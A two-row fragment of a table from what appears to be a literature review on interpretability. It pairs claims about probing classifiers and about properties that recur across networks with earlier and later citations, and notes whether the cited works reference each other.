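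| A probe can fail because it tests for the wrong property | Hupkes and colleagues (2017) | Nanda's comment on the Othello model | No |
| Properties that recur across networks are more credible | Dalvi and colleagues (2018); Bau and colleagues (2018) | Bricken and colleagues (2023) | No, though both cite *Convergent learning* |
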